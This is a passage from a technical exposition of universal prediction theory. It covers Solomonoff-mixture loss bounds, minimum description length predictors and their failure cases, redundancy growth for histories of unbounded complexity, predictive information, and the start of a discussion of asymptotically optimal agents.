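The excess grows only with the square root of the unavoidable loss L_μ, so the ratio L_ξ/L_μ approaches one as L_μ grows. For a deterministic source, L_μ is zero and only the last term remains. Under the universal prior, that term is the earlier limit of 2K(μ) · ln 2.

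### A million flips of a biased coin

Suppose K(μ) = 100 for the coin with 30% heads. Each flip carries on average −0.3 log₂ 0.3 − 0.7 log₂ 0.7 ≈ 0.881 bits of information, so the shortest program that prints a million flips is almost certainly about 881,000 bits long. The deterministic bound therefore allows about 881,000 errors, while always guessing tails gives about 300,000, so the bound is as useless here as it was for the fair coin.

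The loss bound depends on the 100 bits of the coin's rule rather than the 881,000 bits of its history. A predictor that knows the coin makes 300,000 errors on average, since no strategy does better than guessing tails every time. The bound allows the mixture about 13,000 more. For a deterministic source with the same K(μ), it allows at most 138 errors in total. The table shows how the number of extra errors allowed changes with the number of flips.

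| Flips | Unavoidable errors | Further errors the bound allows | Further errors per flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 546 | 0.55 |
| 1,000,000 | 300,000 | 13,036 | 0.013 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 300,000,000 | 408,000 | 0.0004 |

After a thousand flips, the bound is still uninformative, because it allows 846 errors and random guessing would make about 500. By a billion flips, the mixture predicts nearly as well as a predictor given the coin's true bias.

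For this coin, the convergence theorem gives a much better limit. The mixture guesses heads only if it assigns heads a higher probability than tails. Its forecast is then far enough from the true one to use up at least 0.08 of the 69.3 that the theorem allows in total, so on average it guesses heads on at most 866 flips. A guess of heads is wrong 70% of the time and a guess of tails 30%, so each guess of heads adds 0.4 expected errors. The mixture's expected excess is therefore at most about 347 errors, however often we flip the coin. The general bound is looser because it has to cover sources whose odds stay close to even. For them, a tiny inaccuracy in the forecast reverses the guess, and such inaccuracies may persist for a long time.

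### The overfitting objection

Overfitting means mistaking accidents in past data for a pattern. A collection of deterministic programs looks prone to this, because a program stays in the collection only if it reproduces the whole history exactly, including the noise. People who fit a curve to measurements, by contrast, do not expect it to pass through every point. *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction* notes that it is strange that a simple model known to be wrong can predict better than a complicated one that has fitted all the data so far. The post attributes this to the data mixing what we want to model with things we would like to ignore. A predictor that must reproduce all the data seems unable to ignore those things.

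Every surviving program has to encode the noise, so this requirement does not favour bad models over good ones. Suppose that the million flips contain exactly 300,000 heads, and that the machine for the 30% coin takes 100 bits to describe while the machine for a fair coin takes 20. The 30% machine starts with less weight by a factor of 2^80. But a fraction of about 2^(−881,291) of its random inputs reproduce the history, compared with 2^(−1,000,000) for the fair coin. Programs based on the 30% coin therefore end up with about 2^118,629 times the weight of those based on the fair coin. They gain about 0.119 bits per flip, which makes up for their 80 extra bits of description after roughly 670 flips.

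The past noise does not affect the surviving programs' forecasts either. Once a program based on the 30% machine has accounted for the history, its next input bits are still undetermined, and 30% of the possibilities produce heads. A program can also have a spurious pattern built in, but this raises its weight only if the pattern saves more bits than it takes to describe. That seldom happens with random flips, because few random strings have a description much shorter than themselves.

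Another commenter on the post observes that some surviving programs reproduce the flips so far but print only zeros after some later point. These programs stay in the mixture until they make a wrong prediction. Each one has to specify when the zeros begin, which lowers its weight, and dominance limits the total error they can add to the mixture's predictions.

Participants in the same discussion also disagree about whether the best hypothesis keeps getting longer. One replies that this depends on what counts as a hypothesis. A deterministic program that reproduces the coin flips gets longer as the history does, while the program for the probability distribution stays at 100 bits. The guarantee for random sources depends only on the length of the distribution's program.

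The objection still applies to actual computers, which cannot feasibly find even one program that exactly reproduces a large, noisy data set. This was the post's original complaint. The stochastic representation can avoid the problem. Veness and colleagues built an agent that approximates AIXI with a mixture of much simpler models, which output probabilities and so need not store the noise. The reply to the objection also depends on using all the surviving programs, so it does not apply to a predictor that uses only the shortest one.

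### Chance and ignorance

Since the two representations give the same forecasts, we cannot tell from the forecasts whether μ describes real chance or incomplete information, the two readings Hutter gives. One commenter on *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction* compares a true random number generator to a lookup table built into the laws of physics, and the comparison is exact for any finite number of flips. The predictor's success therefore cannot settle whether quantum events involve real chance.

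The mixture can remove some kinds of ignorance. Suppose the flips come from a pseudo-random generator, a short program that expands a starting number, or seed, into a long sequence that looks random. Suppose also that the generator, the seed and the rule for 30% heads take 400 bits together. Describing the flips with the 30% coin takes 100 bits plus 0.881 bits per flip, which exceeds 400 bits after about 340 flips. Until then the mixture mostly treats the generator as a coin. Soon afterwards it predicts almost every flip correctly, because the 400-bit program has most of the weight. Longer programs need more flips to gain that weight. Since no program computes K, the predictor can never rule out a shorter description that has yet to gain much weight, even after treating a sequence as random for a million flips.

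A commenter on the LessWrong post *intuitive explanation of aixi* argues that AIXI does believe in "objective randomness", so far as the concept has any meaning, because its programs divide into a description of a machine and the random bits the machine reads. The theorem permits this division but does not make it the only correct one. A machine can run its input as a program, so the same bit may count as noise in one description and as an instruction in another. The choice of description doesn't affect AIXI, because its formula uses only the total probability of each percept. But an agent that seeks information has to distinguish noise from instructions, since otherwise it could watch a fair coin forever without learning anything that improved its forecasts.

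## Predicting from the single shortest program

A predictor that keeps only the shortest program that fits the history loses the probabilities that come from combining the weights of all the programs that fit. It is still appealing because Occam's razor recommends the simplest explanation of the data rather than an average over all explanations. The minimum description length (MDL) principle makes this precise by selecting the hypothesis that compresses the data most.

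### One-part MDL

The most literal method finds the shortest program that prints the history, lets it run on, and predicts whatever it prints next. Its forecasts are all 0 or 1, so it cannot express doubt. Hutter (2005), in *Sequential Predictions Based on Algorithmic Complexity*, concentrates on a more promising version, which replaces the sum that defines the universal prior M with its largest term:

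m(x) = 2^(−Km(x))

The forecast for a symbol a after the history x is m(xa)/m(x). If the shortest program for the history is 50 bits long and the shortest program for the history followed by a 1 is 52 bits long, the forecast for 1 is 2^(−2), or 1/4. The symbol with the highest forecast is the one whose continuation has the shortest program. Hutter calls this method of guessing one-part MDL, because a single program encodes both the rule and the noise.

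The probabilities that m assigns to whole strings are very close to those of M. It dominates all computable distributions, and on almost every sequence that a computable source produces, the ratio M/m stays bounded as the history grows. Since the earlier proofs relied heavily on dominance, one might expect m to predict about as well as M.

But m is not a semimeasure, because its forecasts for the possible next symbols can add up to more than one. If the shortest program for the history prints 0 next, m's forecast for 0 is 1, and its forecast for 1 is positive. On a computable sequence, the forecasts add up to more than one at all but finitely many steps.

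### Computable sequences

m predicts the symbols that actually occur very well. Km is a whole number that never falls as the history grows, and it rises by at least one bit whenever the forecast for the true symbol is below 1. If the shortest program for the whole sequence is K bits long, this can happen at most K times. At every other step m's forecast for the true symbol is exactly 1, whereas M's forecast never reaches 1.

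A high forecast for the true symbol is little use if the wrong symbols have high forecasts too. Hutter shows that m's forecasts for wrong symbols, summed over all time, are at most 2^K. The strings that match the true sequence until a wrong last symbol have a total probability of at most one under M, and so also under m. Dividing by m of the history, which is at least 2^(−K), gives the bound. These forecasts therefore converge to zero, but for a sequence with a 500-bit program the bound would allow a wrong symbol to have a forecast of 1 for 2^500 steps. Hutter remarks that convergence would then be of purely academic interest.

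He also proves a limit proportional to K³, but its constant depends on the universal machine and can be enormous. In his example, the program consisting of s zeros prints zeros forever. The string of s ones is a prefix that makes the machine run programs for an ordinary universal machine. Each of the remaining s-bit strings is a program that prints zeros and then switches to ones, with one program for each switching time up to 2^s − 2.

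Suppose the true sequence is zeros forever. At each of the first 2^s − 2 steps, one s-bit program prints a 0 next and another prints a 1, so m gives both symbols the same forecast. With s = 64 this lasts for about 1.8 × 10^19 steps, even though the sequence is so simple. Under M, the programs that switch later outweigh the one that switches now, and the forecasts for 1 add up to only about 44 over the whole period. Hutter considers this machine about as reasonable as an ordinary one, since ordinary programs need only a 64-bit prefix to run on it. He leaves open whether some more natural machine avoids the problem.

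### A coin with probability 3/8

With a random source, m can fail to converge. For example, suppose a coin lands heads with probability 3/8. Km is always a whole number, so every forecast of m is a power of one half (1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on). The closest of these to 3/8 are 1/4 and 1/2, which are both 1/8 away. The forecast for heads is therefore wrong by at least 1/8 after every history, even though a short program computes the coin's probabilities.

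Rescaling the forecasts to add up to one does not fix this. With two symbols, the possible values become 1/(1 + 2^z) for whole numbers z, which include 1/5, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5. The coin's probability of 3/8 is still 1/24 away from the nearest of these, and a coin with probability 5/12 is 1/12 away.

An efficient code for this coin uses about 1.415 bits for each head and 0.678 bits for each tail. On almost every sequence of flips, Km stays within a fixed number of bits of the code's total length, so the product of m's forecasts is right to within a constant factor. Every single forecast is still wrong, because each flip adds a whole number of bits to Km, sometimes zero. M avoids this because it adds the weights of many programs, and the ratio of two such sums need not be a power of one half.

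### When wrong forecasts lead to losses

An inaccurate forecast does not always lead to a bad decision. The best guess for the 3/8 coin is tails, and a forecast of 1/3 for heads leads to the same guess. Hutter therefore asks separately whether m's expected loss at each step approaches that of predicting with μ. It does so on computable sequences, for any loss function with values between 0 and 1, though possibly slowly. For random sources, he proves three negative results, each with a computable source chosen for the purpose.

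| Actions available | Loss functions covered | Universal machines covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more | At least one | All | m's loss exceeds the optimum by a fixed ratio at every step |
| Two | At least one, which may depend on the machine | All | With probability at least 1/2, m's loss exceeds the optimum by a fixed ratio at infinitely many steps |
| Any number | Every one in which no single action is best for all outcomes | At least one, specially built | With high probability, m's loss does not converge to the optimum |

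For the first result, let the source print a 1 with probability 2/5. Betting on 0 loses 1 if a 1 appears, betting on 1 loses 2/3 if a 0 appears, and abstaining always loses 3/8. Both bets have an expected loss of 0.4, so abstaining, at 0.375, is best. But a predictor abstains only if its forecast probability of a 1 lies between 3/8 and 7/16, and m's rescaled forecasts never fall between 1/3 and 1/2. A predictor based on m therefore always bets, and over a million steps it loses 400,000 on average instead of 375,000. The proof uses only the set of values that m's forecasts can take, so it holds for every machine.

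The third result covers ordinary error counting, but it needs a machine designed to make m predict badly. Hutter illustrates this with a machine that, after an initial 1, copies its input to its output but holds back each run of ones until the next 0 arrives. Printing a history of n symbols followed by a 0 takes n + 2 bits. Printing the same history followed by a 1 takes n + 3, because the program must supply another 0 before the 1 appears. For a fair coin, m's rescaled forecasts are therefore 2/3 for 0 and 1/3 for 1. If the loss is 1 for wrongly guessing 0 and 2/3 for wrongly guessing 1, predicting with m means guessing 0, which has an expected loss of 1/2, compared with 1/3 for guessing 1.

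Averaging corrects the bias on the same machine. The next symbol is a 1 if the input continues with 10, 110, 1110 or any longer run of ones that ends in a 0. Together these inputs have exactly the weight of the single program that prints the 0, so averaging over them gives each symbol a probability of 1/2. (Hutter makes the machine universal by running an ordinary universal machine behind a long prefix of zeros, which rarely provides a shorter program for a random history.)

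It remains open whether m can fail at plain error counting on every universal machine. Hutter expects it can, because properties in this field usually hold for all universal machines or for none. He claims only that a guarantee for m would need further assumptions about the source, not that m fails on sequences that occur in practice.

### Naming a probability model first

Two-part MDL also keeps a single hypothesis, but the hypothesis is a probability distribution. It selects the distribution ν that minimises

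K(ν) − log₂ ν(x)

where K(ν) is the number of bits needed to name the model and −log₂ ν(x) is the number needed to encode the history with its help. The predictor then uses the forecasts of ν, which can be 3/8 or any other computable number. If the only candidates were a fair coin that takes 20 bits to name and the 3/8 coin, which takes 100, the predictor would start with the fair coin and change to the correct one after roughly 1,800 flips.

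Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, point out that much of machine learning approximates this method. Someone who trains a neural network with a complexity penalty and then predicts with that network alone has in effect selected one model by its description length. Using one model usually takes much less computation than averaging over a class.

If a countable class of models contains the true distribution μ, forecasts from the single shortest program converge to the true probabilities with probability one. When each model ν has weight 2^(−K(ν)), the expected sum of squared errors is at most 21 · 2^K(μ), compared with K(μ) · ln 2 for the mixture. If K(μ) is 100 bits, these bounds are about 2.7 × 10^31 and 69.

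*Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (Hutter, 2009) explains the gap with a list of deterministic hypotheses in order of complexity. MDL uses the first one that the data have not contradicted, and a wrong prediction may eliminate only that one. If the true hypothesis is number N on the list, MDL can make N − 1 errors. With averaging, each error removes at least half of the remaining weight, so weights proportional to 1/i² for the i-th hypothesis allow only about 2 log₂ N errors. For N = 1,000,000, MDL can make 999,999 errors, while averaging can make only about 40.

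The general bound for MDL cannot be improved, apart from the constant factor. Poland and Hutter show this even for a class of coins only: a fair one and N others whose probabilities of heads are 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on towards 1/2. If all have equal weight and the fair coin is the true one, MDL's total squared error is at least (N − 4)/84, while the mixture's is at most ln(N + 1). However, the squared error at step n shrinks roughly as 1/n for a very long time, which Poland and Hutter consider tolerable in practice. The error can be worse when the alternatives to the true environment are deterministic. If they switch from ones to zeros at different times, one variant of the MDL predictor gives the true symbol a probability of only 1/2 for N − 1 steps.

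Hutter's 2009 theorem extends convergence from the next symbol to the entire future, including events such as "all the ravens still to come are black", which depend on infinitely many observations. The largest difference between the selected model's probability and the true probability of any future event tends to zero with probability one. The data need not be independent, and their statistics may change over time.

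The proof compares the probability that a model assigns to the history with the probability that the true distribution assigns to it. If the ratio of the first to the second tends to zero, MDL eventually stops selecting the model. If it does not, a generalisation of a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins implies that the model's forecasts merge with the true ones. MDL may still alternate between two models forever, but their predictions eventually become nearly the same.

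The theorem gives no rate of convergence. Suppose there are only two hypotheses, that the sequence is all ones or that it is n ones followed by endless zeros, and the second is true but more complex. MDL chooses the simpler hypothesis until the first zero appears, so until then it is wrong about the distant future, and n can be arbitrarily large.

Selecting a model does not remove the need for realizability either. Hutter calls it an exaggeration to claim that MDL, unlike Bayesian prediction, can be used when the true distribution is outside the class. MDL can be run in that case, but it predicts well essentially only when the true distribution is close to some model in the class.

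### Close priors with different predictions

One-part and two-part MDL are closely related, even though their convergence results differ. Poland and Hutter show in *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction* that m(x) equals the largest value of 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x) among all computable distributions ν, up to a constant factor independent of x. Yet two-part MDL, which selects from those distributions, gives forecasts that converge for the 3/8 coin, while m's forecasts never do.

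A constant factor matters because a forecast is the ratio of two successive values of the prior. If two priors always agree to within a factor of 2, their forecasts can still differ by a factor of 4 at any step, and this difference need not shrink as the history grows. Hutter shows that Vitányi and Li were wrong to infer, from a constant-factor agreement between m and μ, that choosing the continuation with the highest m is asymptotically as good as choosing the one with the highest μ.

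Constant factors do not prevent M and ξ from converging, because both are semimeasures as well as dominant. The proof for random sources bounds the squared differences between forecasts by their relative entropy, and this bound can fail when the forecasts add up to more than one. Rescaling m makes its forecasts add up to one, but the rescaling factors can accumulate without limit over a long history, so the rescaled m may no longer be dominant.

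The complexity K, which requires programs to halt, gives an even clearer example. K(x) differs from −log₂ M(x) by at most a term that grows logarithmically with the length of x, but Hutter constructs a universal machine on which the shortest program for any string ending in 1 is one bit shorter than the shortest program for the same string with its last symbol changed to 0. On this machine, a predictor that chooses the continuation with the smallest K predicts 1 at every step, even after a million zeros.

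## Histories whose complexity never stops growing

The convergence theorems compare the mixture with an environment whose program has a fixed length, while the history grows without end. Some histories also keep gaining new structure, so no fixed program accounts for all of it. Whether growing complexity harms a predictor depends on which part of the history's description is growing.

### Model and noise

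As in two-part MDL, a program can first describe μ and then use it to encode the history x_1:n. The history complexity is therefore at most about

K(μ) + log₂ 1/μ(x_1:n)

and for most histories that μ produces, no program is much shorter. The first term is the model part and the second is the noise part.

Of the roughly 881,000 bits needed for a million flips of the coin with 30% heads, all but 100 are noise. The noise does not stop the mixture from converging to μ, because a forecaster who knows μ faces the same noise. The mixture's total log loss on the history is −ln ξ(x_1:n), the informed forecaster's is −ln μ(x_1:n), and the noise cancels when we subtract one from the other. The average of the difference is the redundancy:

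D_n = E[ln(μ(x_1:n)/ξ(x_1:n))]

D_n is the mixture's expected excess log loss over the first n steps. The proof for random sources already used the fact that the total expected squared error of the first n forecasts is at most D_n, which is at most K(μ) · ln 2.

The model part cannot grow if one finite program computes μ. If no such program exists, there may still be a program for each n that computes the probabilities of all histories up to length n. Dominance applies to that program up to length n, so D_n is at most about ln 2 times the program's length. The programs' lengths increase without limit as n grows, like the monotone complexity of a sequence that no program prints, and how useful this bound is depends on how fast they increase.

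### Four rates of growth

If a finite program computes μ, D_n never exceeds a constant.

D_n grows logarithmically if μ belongs to a family with d unknown real parameters, such as the bias of a coin or the chances of rain after a wet day and after a dry one. A mixture over such a family is an integral over all parameter values, so the true values have zero weight and the usual bound, ln(1/w), is infinite. Hutter therefore includes the weight of neighbouring values. After n observations, one can typically estimate a parameter to within about 1/√n, and any values that close to the true ones predict the history almost equally well. These values fill a fraction of roughly n^(−d/2) of the parameter space. Replacing w with this fraction gives a D_n of about (d/2) · ln n, plus a constant that depends on the prior and on how strongly the probabilities respond to the parameters. In bits, each parameter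 adds ½ log₂ n, which after a million observations is about 10 bits, enough to write the parameter to three decimal places.

A redundancy that grows forever can still be small. For the coin with 30% heads and a uniform prior over all biases, Hutter's formula gives a D_n of about 6.8 after a million flips and 10.2 after a billion. D_n would pass 69.3, the limit for an environment with a 100-bit program, only after about 10^60 flips.

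D_n follows a power law if new structure keeps appearing in the history at an ever slower rate. In an example explained below, the environment has an endless list of yes-or-no facts, and a million steps reveal about 1,772 of them. Each fact adds one bit to D_n when it first appears. D_n grows linearly if new structure appears at a steady rate, such as 50 bits in every thousand steps.

| Growth of D_n | Example | D_n at n = 1,000,000 | D_n/n at n = 1,000,000 | D_n at n = 1,000,000,000 |
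|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | A 100-bit program for μ | at most 69 | 0.00007 | at most 69 |
| Logarithmic | 100 unknown real parameters (leading term) | 691 | 0.0007 | 1,036 |
| Power law | An endless list of facts | 1,228 | 0.0012 | 38,850 |
| Linear | A new 50-bit rule every 1,000 steps | 34,657 | 0.035 | 34,657,000 |

The endless list takes less than twice as many bits to describe as the 100 parameters at a million steps, but over 37 times as many at a billion.

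### Convergence on average

Since the total expected squared error is at most D_n, the average per step is at most D_n/n. If D_n grows more slowly than n, this average tends to zero, and the mixture's forecasts converge to those of μ on average over time. Veness and colleagues show that this can happen even if the true environment is not in the class. For any model ρ in the class with weight w, D_n is at most ln(1/w) plus the redundancy of predicting with ρ alone. The average error therefore tends to zero if the class contains at least one model whose redundancy grows more slowly than n.

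This is weaker than the convergence that follows from a constant bound, where the error at each step tends to zero with probability one. Suppose a deterministic environment follows a rule that takes 50 bits to describe, and switches to a new rule of the same length at steps 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and so on. As before, the likelier-symbol predictor makes at most one error per bit of the description, plus a constant for the timetable. The first million steps involve 11 rules, which allow 550 errors, or 0.055% of steps. The first billion involve 21 rules, which allow 1,050 errors, or about 0.0001%. The predictor keeps making errors even though their share tends to zero, and just after each change it may do no better than a predictor that has seen no data.

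With d unknown parameters, D_n also grows logarithmically, but the typical error shrinks steadily instead of returning in bursts, because step n adds about d/(2n) to D_n. For binary symbols and 100 parameters, the forecast is off by more than 0.1 at an average of at most about 35,000 steps in the first million, and at most about 17,000 more in the rest of the first billion.

The loss bound for random sources also holds with D_n in place of ln(1/w). If a forecaster who knows μ loses 0.3 per step on average, then with the power law in the table, the bound allows the mixture to lose up to 0.057 more per step over a million steps, and up to 0.0097 more over a billion. With linear growth, it allows up to 0.36 more per step, however long the history is.

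### A new rule every thousand steps

In the linear example, the environment switches to a new 50-bit rule every 1,000 steps, forever. A program for the first n steps consists of a short routine and n/1,000 rules, so it is about 0.05n bits long. The mixture can therefore make errors on up to about 5% of steps, whether n is a million or a billion. If the rule instead changed at random times, once every 1,000 steps on average, describing those times would take another 11.4 bits per rule and raise the limit to about 6.1%.

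The mixture may do better than this if the rules have something in common, but no predictor can rely on that. If each rule is 50 arbitrary bits followed by 950 zeros, for example, the mixture soon learns to expect the zeros. Averaged over all possible choices of the arbitrary bits, any predictor still gets 25 of them wrong in each block. Its error rate therefore stays at 2.5%, and its forecasts do not converge, even on average, to those of someone who knows the rules.

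The same history can also be described as coming from an environment that flips a fair coin for each of the 50 bits. A short program computes the probabilities, which are 1/2 for the first 50 symbols of a block and 0 or 1 for the rest. K(μ) is then a small constant, D_n is bounded, and the 25 errors per block are unavoidable noise. The mixture makes the same forecasts under both descriptions, but in the first we compare it with a forecaster who knows every future rule, and in the second with one who knows only how the rules arise. A predictor therefore cannot distinguish a linearly growing part of the model from noise.

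### Predictive information

Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001), in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, separate structure from noise without choosing a model. They start from the entropy S(N), the average number of bits that an ideal code needs for N symbols from a source whose statistics do not change over time. It has two parts:

S(N) = S₀ · N + S₁(N)

The first part grows linearly, and the remainder, S₁(N), must grow more slowly than N. The predictive information is the number of bits by which knowing the past shortens the description of the future. For a past of length T and a future of length T′, it is S(T) + S(T′) − S(T + T′). The linear parts cancel, leaving S₁(T) when the future is endless. For a fair coin, S(N) is exactly N, so the predictive information is zero.

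Bialek and colleagues demonstrate this on three simulated chains of a billion spins, each pointing up or down. In the first chain, neighbouring spins influence each other with a fixed strength. In the second, the strength changes to a new random value every 400,000 spins. In the third, distant spins influence each other too, and all the strengths change at the same intervals. The total entropy grows almost linearly in all three, and its graphs look qualitatively the same. The chains differ in S₁, the part that remains after the linear part is subtracted. S₁ is constant for the first chain, where there is nothing to learn beyond the last spin. It grows logarithmically for the second, where there is one strength to learn, and as a power law for the third, where longer stretches of spins reveal weaker and weaker influences.

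If the source has d unknown parameters, S₁(N) is about (d/2) · log₂ N, which is the logarithmic D_n expressed in bits. The two agree because the predictive information then equals the information the data contain about the parameters, which is also the redundancy of the Bayes mixture, averaged over the parameters. The slope of S₁ gives the learning curve, the number of extra bits needed to encode the next symbol because the predictor doesn't yet know the source perfectly.

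One worked example of a power law is learning the shape of a smooth probability curve. More data can support finer detail. The method in effect divides the curve's range into bins, each of which behaves like a parameter, and the number of bins grows as √N, where N is the number of observations. If the curve's smoothness scale equals the width of its range, the predictive information after a million observations is about 720 bits, compared with 10 bits for one unknown parameter.

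Richer families of curves have exponents closer to one. When the exponent reaches one, the structure becomes part of S₀ · N and predictive information is lost, as in the example with arbitrary bits. The same reasoning means that useful information is always a vanishing fraction of what an observer collects. (A senior colleague told Bialek and his coauthors that this was an argument for changing fields before becoming too expert.)

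These long-run rates may take a lot of data to appear, even when there is only one parameter. Bialek and colleagues consider a density on the interval from 0 to 2π proportional to exp(−sin αx), with α unknown. A large enough wrong value of α makes the curve oscillate so fast that nearly every data point lies on a crest, so it fits the data better than the true value does. If the prior allows values of α up to a very high limit, the predictor learns almost nothing until it has enough data to rule out all these wrong values, and then it suddenly finds the right one.

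### Facts that never run out

Łukasz Dębowski's Santa Fe processes are a simple source of endless structure. Each symbol is a pair of a number k and a bit Z_k, which we can read as "fact k is true" or "fact k is false". The process picks k afresh at every step, favouring small numbers, but it sets each bit only once, by a coin flip, so fact 17 has the same answer whenever it comes up.

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, independently studied the same construction to explain how the errors of large neural networks fall as they receive more data. His predictor memorises every fact it has seen and counts an error when a new one appears. If fact i has probability θ_i, it is still unseen after n steps with probability (1 − θ_i)^n, so the expected error at the next step is

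Σ θ_i · (1 − θ_i)^n, summed over all facts i.

With m equally likely facts, the expected error is (1 − 1/m)^n, which falls exponentially with n. Suppose instead that the probabilities θ_i fall as i^(−(1+α)), a power law like Zipf's law for word frequencies. Facts with a probability well above 1/n have almost certainly appeared, while much rarer ones probably have not. The expected error is then proportional to n^(−β), where β = α/(1 + α).

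For α = 1, we can use the probabilities 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on. Hutter's formula then gives an error of about 0.886/√n, which is 0.0009 after a million steps. By then, about 1,772 different facts have appeared, and each adds one bit to the model part. Choosing which fact to mention adds about 2.95 bits of noise at every step, or nearly three million bits over the million steps. Learning is much slower for α = 0.1. A third of the symbols still concern new facts after a million steps, and nearly a tenth do after a trillion.

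*Multiperiodic Processes* (Dębowski, 2023) gives the corresponding law for information. In the notation used here, the information that one long stretch of the process carries about the next grows as n^(1/(1+α)). Its slope is proportional to n^(−α/(1+α)), so the two results agree. The paper also looks for sources that have power-law structure but no linear noise, unlike the Santa Fe process, where the random choice of k produces the noise.

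Some Santa Fe processes have finite complexity. Dębowski (2014) notes in *Hilberg Exponents* that the process as a whole, including the coin flips that fix the facts, has computable probabilities. Relative to that description, the redundancy of ξ is bounded. But once the coin has fixed the facts, a forecaster who knows them all has an infinite table that, with probability one, no finite program can print. Relative to this forecaster, the redundancy grows as a power law. The choice of comparison matters here as it did for the 50-bit rules, but here the mixture converges on average under either description.

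In *Is Natural Language a Perigraphic Process?* (2017), Dębowski replaces the coin flips with one fixed sequence of bits that no short program can reproduce. He calls a process perigraphic if the number of these bits that a reader can infer from a text grows as a power of the text's length. A coin of unknown bias is not perigraphic, because its structure grows only logarithmically. Bialek and colleagues see hints that language may belong to the power-law class.

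Hutter bases his argument for unbounded complexity on the exponents found in experiments on neural networks. The error of a model with finitely many parameters typically falls as n^(−1/2) or n^(−1), depending on how one measures it, but the experiments found exponents below 1/2. Hutter conjectures that explaining this variety of exponents requires data of unbounded complexity. Such curves cannot prove the conjecture, because a mixture of finitely many exponentials can look like a power law over any range that an experiment covers. In his own test, Hutter took the first 20,469 words of a book and computed the learning curve for a task that assigns each word to a class. The curve is close to a power law for moderate n but eventually falls faster, because the text contains only finitely many different words.

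Hutter calls his model totally unrealistic as a description of deep learning, though he believes it captures a true reason for the power laws. More recent work has kept the basic idea. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) associates exponential curves with homogeneous environments and power laws with a heavy tail of rare situations. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) connects word frequencies to learning curves through two intermediate laws, one for vocabulary growth and one for entropy growth.

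Facts that build on one another can produce a different curve. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) studies data generated by a hierarchy of rules, somewhat as a grammar generates sentences. In the basic version, with v symbols, m rules for each symbol and L levels, the error stays high until the number of examples approaches v · m^L and then drops. With v = 10 and m = 5, that is 6,250 examples for four levels and about 3.9 million for eight, even though eight levels have only twice as many rules. Experiments with deep neural networks confirm this scaling. The Bayes mixture has a limit on errors proportional to the length of the rules' description, so the steep growth in examples is partly due to how such networks learn, not only to how much there is to know.

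### When a long history helps

A longer history can also reduce future errors. After l symbols, the bound from Chernov and colleagues is about [K(μ | x_1:l) + K(l)] · ln 2, which falls when the history contains information about μ. For example, suppose the first l symbols are an incompressible program for the digits of π, and the rest of the sequence consists of those digits. The original bound is about l bits. After the first l symbols, the new bound is only K(l), which is at most a few dozen bits for l = 10,000.

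The term K(l) tends to increase with the length of the history, but it cannot be left out because some histories are misleading. Suppose a fair coin lands tails l times in a row. The mixture then gives heads a probability of about 2^(−K(l)), although the true probability is still 1/2. Its expected excess log loss on the next flip is about 0.35 · K(l). The theorem about average error can ignore such runs because a fair coin hardly ever produces them.

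Chernov and colleagues therefore replace K(l) with a measure of how unusual the history is. The randomness deficiency of x is log₂(M(x)/μ(x)), where M is the universal prior. It is large when x is much more regular than expected under μ. For l tails from a fair coin, it is about l. For typical histories it is small, and the new bound contains only the complexity of the deficiency.

The conditional complexity K(μ | x) also has to change, because a program that receives x as input also receives the length of x. In the earlier example of l zeros followed by endless ones, the length of the first l symbols gives the exact position of the switch, so K(μ | x) is tiny just before the predictor makes a large error. The alternative, which appeared earlier in *Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, lets the program read the history from the start but does not mark where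 the history ends. This complexity never increases as the history gets longer.

One example is an environment that endlessly repeats n 0s followed by a 1. After the first 1 appears, the earlier bound is about K(n) bits, which is 20 or more for most n near a million. The refined bound is about K(K(n)), the complexity of the number K(n), which is only a few bits.

Past information can also reduce errors in an environment that keeps changing. Suppose the environment that changes its rule every 1,000 steps has only 20 rules and picks one at random each time. Describing them all takes 1,000 bits. Once all 20 have appeared, specifying the next one takes only log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits, so the limit falls from 50 errors per thousand steps to about 4. If the environment went through the 20 rules in a fixed order, the total number of errors would be finite.

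These bounds assume that the predictor sees each symbol after guessing it. Chernov and colleagues point out that if it learns only whether its guess was right, it may have to try every possibility. A sequence that repeats one of 256 symbols contains 8 bits of information, but finding the right symbol can take 255 errors, so the number of errors can grow exponentially with the complexity.

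## Acting: what deterministic and stochastic classes allow an agent to learn

A predictor sees the true symbol even when it guesses wrong, but an agent sees only what follows from the action it took. If it pulls the left lever of a slot machine, it does not find out what the right lever would have paid. The prediction bounds hold for every sequence of actions, so AIXI learns to predict the consequences of its own actions accurately. But *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* points out that this accuracy generally does not extend to actions AIXI never takes. The environment's complexity limits the agent's prediction errors but does not guarantee that it acts well.

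### One move that cannot be undone

Suppose an environment offers two actions, left and right, and only the first choice matters. Every reward is 1 if the agent starts with left and 0 if it starts with right. A program for this environment needs only a few bits, and so does a program for its mirror image, in which right is the good choice.

Before its first move, the agent cannot tell which of the two environments it is in. If it goes left, it loses all reward in the mirror image, and if it goes right, it loses all reward in the original. After a million steps, an agent that chose wrongly has missed a million units of reward. Its predictions are still excellent, because it can infer every later reward from a single reward of 0. An agent can therefore suffer a permanent loss even in an environment that is deterministic and about as simple as an environment can be.

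No guarantee that compares the agent with a perfectly informed one from the first step can therefore hold in every computable environment. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, instead compare the two from wherever the agent has got to. The value of a policy π in environment μ after the history h is

V_μ^π(h) = (1/Γ_t) · E[γ_t r_t + γ_t+1 r_t+1 + …]

where t is the current step, γ_k is the discount on the reward at step k, and Γ_t is the sum of all discounts from step t onwards. Dividing by Γ_t keeps the value between 0 and 1 when rewards lie in that range. V_μ^* is the highest value that any policy can achieve from the same history. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if V_μ^* − V_μ^π tends to zero in every environment of the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this difference over the first n steps tends to zero, so it may make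 infinitely many serious mistakes as long as they take up a vanishing share of its time.

An agent that has made the wrong first move counts as optimal under both definitions, because its value and the best available value are both 0. Lattimore and Hutter consider this unavoidable for agents that learn in environments with inescapable states.

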